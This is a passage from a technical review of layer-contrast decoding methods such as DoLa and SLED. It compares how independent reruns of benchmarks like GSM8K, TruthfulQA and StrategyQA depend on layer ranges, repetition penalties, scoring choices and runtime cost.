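| Mixtral-8×7B | 71.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 60.4 | 36.1 |

In these tests, DoLa could choose its reference layer from all the earlier layers, whereas Chuang and colleagues first use validation questions to pick a range. The tests therefore show a weakness in DoLa's rule for choosing a layer, but they don't measure how well DoLa works when the range is picked beforehand.

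The SLED paper's appendix contains a fairer comparison, using results that DoLa's first author supplied for the LLaMA 2 models with a restricted range of layers. The table shows these alongside the main results on GSM8K.

| Model | Greedy | DoLa, all layers | DoLa, restricted range | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 14.0 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| 7B chat | 21.1 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| 13B base | 28.7 | 18.9 | 28.8 | 29.3 |
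| 13B chat | 36.5 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 70B base | 56.3 | 43.4 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| 70B chat | 54.6 | 49.1 | 54.4 | 54.8 |

When DoLa used all layers, it scored 10.5 points below SLED on the 13B base model and 13.7 points below on the 70B base model. Restricting DoLa's layer range shrank the gaps to seven and two questions, respectively, out of 1,319. With a suitable range for DoLa, neither method differed much from greedy decoding on this test.

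The Gemma-7B result also depends on the set-up. In 2026, Sakai and colleagues ran DoLa on the same model and questions, but with a restricted range of layers that left out the embedding layer. Accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 36.1% in the earlier test. Gemma, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output. If all layers were available, DoLa's rule would therefore often choose the embedding layer, which just returns the input token.

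A better range doesn't solve every problem, since Gemma-2-2B still lost accuracy on FACTOR's News questions in the same team's tests.

The results mostly held up on the models that Chuang and colleagues used. LLaMA-7B with DoLa scored 62.1% on FACTOR's Wiki questions in the rerun and 62.2% in the original paper. On TruthfulQA, the four LLaMA models with DoLa had MC2 scores 5 to 7 points lower in the rerun than in the original paper, but still 11 to 16 points higher than those of the unmodified models.

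### The repetition penalty can reverse the ranking

Zhang and colleagues also ran their reasoning tests without a repetition penalty, whereas Chuang and colleagues normally run DoLa with a penalty of 1.2. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty for LLaMA-2-13B base on StrategyQA. A penalty of 1 is equivalent to no penalty. The last two columns give the percentage of repeated four-token phrases.

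| Penalty | DoLa accuracy | SLED accuracy | DoLa repetition | SLED repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| 1.02 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 66.4 | 65.7 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 67.2 | 60.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 66.6 | 54.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

SLED leads DoLa by 1.3 points without a penalty, but DoLa leads by 6.3 points when both use DoLa's usual penalty of 1.2. If each method uses its best penalty, SLED leads by 2.2 points. A comparison that gives both methods the same penalty can therefore favour either one, depending on the value.

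The penalty also affects the unmodified model, which scored 66.1% without a penalty. Chuang and colleagues found that their penalty hurt ordinary decoding on StrategyQA and GSM8K, probably because reasoning chains often have to repeat names and numbers.

DoLa is prone to repetition without a repetition penalty. When asked whether one can buy a fair-trade laptop, LLaMA-2-13B with DoLa defined a laptop as a portable computer, went on to define personal digital assistants, and then wrote "A PDA is a PDA" over and over. With SLED, the same model gave a short answer.

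SLED's shorter answers aren't always sound either. When asked whether the moon is visible in Wembley Arena, the model with SLED generated the explanation that London is in the Northern Hemisphere and the moon is in the Southern Hemisphere. StrategyQA scores only the final yes or no, so a false statement like this doesn't lower the score if the final answer is right.

### Separating the contrast from the rest of the method

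Ranade cites three of DoLa's losses to argue that a fixed layer contrast is unreliable. The figures match those in the original papers, but it isn't clear that the contrast caused all three losses.

In the tests that He and colleagues ran for DeLTa, Mistral-7B's score on open-ended TruthfulQA fell from 53.8% to 42.9% with the contrast and the plausibility constraint. With the constraint alone, it was even lower, at 40.9%. Both versions had a repetition penalty of 1.2, while the raw model had none, so the constraint, the penalty or both could account for the fall.

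Adding the contrast raised the combined score by two points but made fewer answers truthful. With the constraint alone, 59.4% of answers were truthful and 81.1% were informative. With DoLa, which adds the contrast, 50.5% were truthful and 91.7% were informative.

The same control makes DoLa look worse on other tests. The table gives GSM8K accuracy.

| Model | Raw model | Constraint only | DoLa, lower layers | DoLa, upper layers |
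|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7 | 81.6 | 76.3 | 67.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.0 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.8 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 45.9 |

In Mistral and Llama, DoLa improved on the raw model by two to three points and the constraint alone by about five, so subtracting a layer removed part of the constraint's gain. DoLa also scored below the constraint alone on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, in all three models and with either range of layers.

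For anyone who samples tokens at random, as He and colleagues did, a simple cut-off gives a larger and more reliable gain than DoLa on these three tests.

The other two losses come from the tests that Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran for ActLCD. DoLa lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, from 88.4 to 84.4. This score combines precision, the share of stated facts that are true, with the number of true facts divided by 128. Precision rose slightly, from 84.7% to 85.2%, but the answers became less complete, with the average number of true facts falling from about 118 to 107. The test used only 120 prompts.

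GLM-4's drop on TruthfulQA, from 56.1% to 48.4%, is the clearest of the three losses because its answers became both less truthful and less informative. Even this loss may be partly due to the readout, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues used Hugging Face's version of DoLa, which leaves out the final normalisation.

In the same team's test of software-package recommendations, DoLa reduced the rate of invented packages in 8 of 18 cases and increased it in 10. For JavaScript, the rate fell from 14.4% to 8.1% in Gemma-2-9B but rose from 12.9% to 22.4% in CodeGemma-7B.

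### SLED in another team's tests

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested SLED on the same models. In each pair of figures below, greedy decoding comes first and SLED second.

| Model | TruthfulQA, true and informative | LongFact | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 → 27.5 | 88.4 → 81.5 | 56.0 → 56.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 → 41.9 | 89.6 → 86.2 | 60.1 → 61.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.9 → 38.0 | 81.3 → 81.5 | 53.2 → 53.5 |
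| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 → 29.4 | 91.5 → 90.6 | 82.1 → 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 → 39.8 | 81.3 → 81.0 | 70.4 → 69.0 |

The SLED paper reported gains of 10 to 29 points on open-ended TruthfulQA for the LLaMA 2 models. Here the largest gain is 1.3 points, and GLM-4's score falls by 14 points.

This test may be unfair to SLED in much the same way as the earlier one was to DoLa. Zhang, Chen and colleagues restricted SLED to half of the layers, although the SLED paper recommends using all of them. They also chose its settings on GSM8K and reused them for the other tests, whereas in the SLED paper the settings were tuned on some of each benchmark's own questions.

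SLED's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. Raising the evolution rate from 2 to 3 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 56.7% to 36.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.5% to 36.6% in Mistral-7B. Both rates are within the range recommended in the SLED paper.

Choosing settings on GSM8K also makes the small gains there less convincing. For four of the models, the table shows the best score from six settings tried on that benchmark, so a gain of less than one point could be due to luck. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, by contrast, a tested setting not used in the table scored 70.4%, which would have removed its loss.

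A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the GSM8K results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues contacted the SLED team and reproduced SLED's StrategyQA and GSM8K scores for four LLaMA 2 models to within 0.6 points. But SLED had barely improved those scores, so reproducing its large gains on open-ended TruthfulQA would have been a more useful check.

### What the TruthfulQA scores measure

Many of the largest gains from layer contrast are on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. A question counts towards MC1 only if one particular true answer, marked as the best, outscores every false one. A third measure, MC3, is the share of true answers that outscore every false answer. MC2 uses the scores of all the answers. If $s_i$ is the total of the token scores for answer $i$, then MC2 for one question is

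$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{true}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

MC1 and MC3 depend only on how the answers rank, but MC2 also depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose a model scores five answers to a question about the capital of British Columbia. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Score | Tripled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | Yes | −9 | −27 |
| Victoria, on Vancouver Island (marked as best) | Yes | −12 | −36 |
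| Vancouver | No | −10 | −30 |
| Surrey | No | −10 | −30 |
| Kelowna | No | −10 | −30 |

MC1 is 0 in both columns, because the answer marked as best ranks last. MC3 is 0.5 in both, because one of the two true answers scores higher than all the false ones. Tripling the scores raises MC2 from 0.49 to 0.87, even though the ranking of the answers stays the same.

If a false answer ranked first, tripling the scores would lower MC2 instead. As the scores spread out, average MC2 approaches the share of questions on which *any* true answer ranks first. That share can be much higher than MC1, which counts only the questions on which the marked answer beats the false ones.

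This helps explain why DoLa raised LLaMA-13B's MC1 score by only 0.6 points, or about five of the 817 questions, but raised its MC2 score by 21.6. DoLa widens the gaps between answers' scores, partly because each excluded token lowers an answer's score by 1,000 points. If the leading answers differ by even one excluded token, that is enough to push MC2 for that question to almost exactly 0 or 1.

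Chuang and colleagues' test of the final softmax supports the same conclusion. Leaving out the softmax raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 score by 11.6 points, but its MC3 score by only 3.9 and its MC1 score by 0.3.

DoLa raised LLaMA-13B's MC3 score from 20.8 to 34.8, so the order of the answers must have changed, not just the spread of their scores. More of the true answers scored above the false ones, though the answers marked as best hardly did better. The change in order could reflect better knowledge, the answers' lengths, or how many of their tokens the constraint excluded.

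A fairer test scores the unmodified model the same way. In their main comparison for SLED, Zhang and colleagues left out the softmax for greedy decoding too. Their appendix gives the usual scores, along with DoLa results from DoLa's first author. Together, the two sets of results show how much of DoLa's MC2 gain on LLaMA 2 comes from the scoring.

| Model | Unmodified, with softmax | Unmodified, without softmax | DoLa, without softmax |
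|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 43.4 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| 7B chat | 51.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| 13B base | 44.3 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| 13B chat | 53.3 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| 70B base | 53.6 | 61.1 | 60.3 |
| 70B chat | 56.3 | 64.2 | 54.5 |

In the 7B base model, 16.0 of the 18.7 points that DoLa seems to add come from leaving out the softmax, which doesn't involve a middle layer. When DoLa and the baseline are scored the same way, DoLa raises MC2 in three of the six models and lowers it in the other three. It lowers MC1 in all six, by 2.0 to 6.6 points.

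SLED does better under this comparison. When scored the same way as the unmodified models, it raised MC2 by 0.7 to 6.4 points and raised MC1 in all six models.

The open-ended version of TruthfulQA avoids these scoring problems but still rewards refusals, and its prompt suggests "I have no comment" as a reply. When Chuang and colleagues subtracted LLaMA-7B's predictions from LLaMA-33B's, the larger model refused 62.7% of the questions. Its truthfulness score rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, while the share of informative answers fell from 69.0% to 45.0%. Most papers therefore combine the two measures.

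Even combined scores aren't comparable between papers. In a test by He and colleagues, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.0%, using sampled answers and a fine-tuned GPT-4 as the judge. In a test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, it scored 28.0%, using greedy answers and GPT-4o mini with reference answers as the judge. DoLa raised the score by about 4 points in the first test and 13 in the second, but the two baselines differ by 16 points. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen some of them, with answers, during training.

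### Effects on the model's confidence

A correction that gets more answers right could still make it harder to tell which answers to trust. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested this in *Decoding Uncertainty* on question answering, summarisation, translation and programming. They discarded each model's outputs one by one, most uncertain first, and measured how quickly the average quality of the rest improved. They compared this with the improvement from discarding the worst outputs first.

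On the resulting scale, 100 means that uncertainty identifies bad outputs as well as their actual quality would. A negative score means that worse outputs tended to look more certain. The table gives averages for two uncertainty measures, the probability of the whole output and the average entropy per token.

| Model | Probability: greedy | Probability: DoLa | Entropy: greedy | Entropy: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
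| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.0 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-RLHF | 23.6 | 19.7 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 30.5 | 30.8 | 26.8 | 25.4 |

DoLa made the uncertainty estimates slightly worse in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the probability-based score fell by only 0.7 to 1.8 points. The losses were larger in translation, particularly for Llama-3-8B.

DoLa also made the models' predictions look more certain. Average entropy on TriviaQA fell from 0.13 to 0.05 in Llama-2, from 0.80 to 0.41 in Llama-3 and from 0.44 to 0.26 in Zephyr. Some of this drop would happen even without contrasting the layers, because the plausibility constraint sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. A system that sends outputs to human review when entropy passes a fixed threshold would therefore need a new threshold once DoLa is switched on.

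SLED's results in this study were far worse, with an average of −19.7 for Llama-2 when uncertainty was based on probability, but the underlying numbers look wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues define this uncertainty as the negative log-likelihood, which can't be negative, yet SLED's average uncertainty on TriviaQA was about −1,721. The calculation probably used SLED's adjusted logits without first converting them to probabilities, so the −19.7 average is weak evidence against the method.

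The study also gives some independent evidence that DoLa can increase repetition. In translations by Llama-3-8B, the share of distinct tokens fell from 0.77 to 0.68 with DoLa. It fell from 0.78 to 0.72 in Llama-2 but barely changed in Zephyr.

### The cost of reading out many layers

Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa increased the time per token by 1% to 8%. Other teams measured much larger slowdowns.

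| Model | Test by | Increase in time per token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Chuang and colleagues | 6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Zhang and colleagues (SLED) | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 54% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 56% |

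The number of layers explains some of the difference. Each readout multiplies a hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which in LLaMA-2-7B is 32,000 by 4,096, or about 131 million numbers. DoLa normally reads out eight layers of a model this size, which takes about 1 billion multiplications. Reading out all 32 takes about 4.2 billion, compared with nearly 7 billion for the model's ordinary calculation. The measured slowdown is smaller than the increase in multiplications, probably because a GPU generating one text at a time spends much of its time loading weights, and all the readouts use the same matrix.

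Each readout takes more computation when the vocabulary is larger. Mistral-7B's vocabulary has about 33,000 tokens and Gemma-2-9B's has about 256,000, which may be why DoLa slows Gemma much more.

SLED's additional calculations add little time. When both methods read out every layer of LLaMA-2-7B, SLED with a scale of 20 took only 4% longer than DoLa. DeLTa slowed Llama-3.1-8B far more than Qwen2.5-7B, although both models have large vocabularies, so much of that difference may come from the implementation rather than the method.

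### Newer models and practical use

The newest models in these independent tests date from 2024. Even Sakai and colleagues' 2026 rerun mainly used the original LLaMA models, Gemma-7B, and Mistral-7B. The CALRD experiments included newer models, but DoLa improved scores by less than a point on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

Results on short answers may not carry over to reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before answering. DoLa tends to make models repeat themselves, which would be more likely to cause problems in such long outputs. A strong repetition penalty could counter this, but it could also stop a model from reusing the numbers and names that its reasoning depends on. Any slowdown per token also adds more total time when the output is longer.

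People who run open models can easily try DoLa because Hugging Face's Transformers library includes it, but that isn't evidence that any product uses it. Users of closed models generally can't apply these corrections themselves, because the corrections require access to the model's hidden states. The company running the model would have to apply them.
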